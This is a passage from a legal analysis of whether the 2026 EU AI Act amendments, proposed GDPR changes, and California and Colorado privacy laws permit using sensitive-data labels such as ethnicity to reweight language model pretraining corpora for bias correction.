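The 2026 amendments did widen this permission. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deletes Article 10(5) and inserts a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to "providers and deployers of other AI systems and models". According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new article creates no duty to look for bias, and it sets several conditions:

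- The processing must be strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.
- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job effectively.
- The company must restrict access and reuse, and apply up-to-date security measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
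- It must not pass the data to anyone else.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes sooner.
- It must record why it needed the data.

The National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that such processing still be allowed only where strictly necessary. The Council, which represents the member states, then restored that standard in its negotiating position, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*.

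Neither Article 4a nor its explanatory recital mentions pretraining corpora, but one could reasonably argue that the article's permission covers them. Article 4a refers to models as well as systems, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that "provider" includes companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market.

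The main difficulty is Article 2(8), which excludes the development of a model from the act until the model goes on the market, and pretraining happens before then. This exclusion can't cancel the permission entirely, because companies also have to correct the training data of high-risk systems before they sell them. It is unsettled whether the exclusion cancels the permission for an ordinary language model.

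Even if Article 4a applies, it fits reweighting badly. A group that publishes a corpus but no model is not a provider. A provider could not publish or share the ethnicity labels, and would have to delete them afterwards. It would also have to show that less sensitive labels, such as region or language, would not work, and that the reweighting was strictly necessary to correct a harmful bias. Necessity would be hard to show while no published experiment has found that population weights change a model's values. The permission is easier to apply to a small audit for a specific kind of discrimination.

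### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Separate proposals to amend the GDPR itself are not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position. The European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the Council and Parliament must then agree on a final text.

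The Council's version includes a new Article 88 bis, which would let developers process personal data to build and run AI on the basis of a legitimate interest. According to KIberblick, many already rely on this basis, although its legality has been disputed. The new article would make the fourth step above easier. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, EU data protection authorities considered the article unnecessary and wanted a clear right to object if lawmakers kept it.

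Another proposal would create an exception for special-category data in AI development. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the exception should apply only when a developer does not aim to process such data but some remains in the material. This could help a company whose web crawl happens to contain posts about illness, but not one that deliberately labels authors by ethnicity or religion. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council's position adds further safeguards.

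Accounts differ on whether the Council's text would narrow the definition of personal data. The Society for Computers and Law reports that the text keeps the current definition and adds a provision on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports criticism that pseudonymous data, such as user IDs, would often fall outside the GDPR. Both could be right, because a new test of who is identifiable can narrow the law's scope without changing the wording of the definition. Under such a test, a developer who replaced page addresses with codes might argue that the labels were no longer personal data.

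Parliament may resist some of this. A joint draft report by two of its committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

### Inferred data under US state law

In the United States, the rules on inferred traits differ between states. Under California's privacy law, inferences that a business draws to profile a consumer are personal information. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences even when the business drew them from public sources. The law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so it would not normally cover a university that builds a corpus.

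Colorado is stricter about sensitive traits. Its rules require consent before a company infers someone's ethnicity, religion or health from other personal data. A company can skip consent for people over 13, but only if the purpose would be obvious to them and the company deletes the inference within 24 hours without sharing it. A developer could perhaps weight pages as it processed them and delete the labels the same day. But few bloggers would find it obvious that a company was inferring their ethnicity to adjust a language model. Colorado's law also exempts publicly available information, but it is unclear whether an inference from a public web page would qualify.
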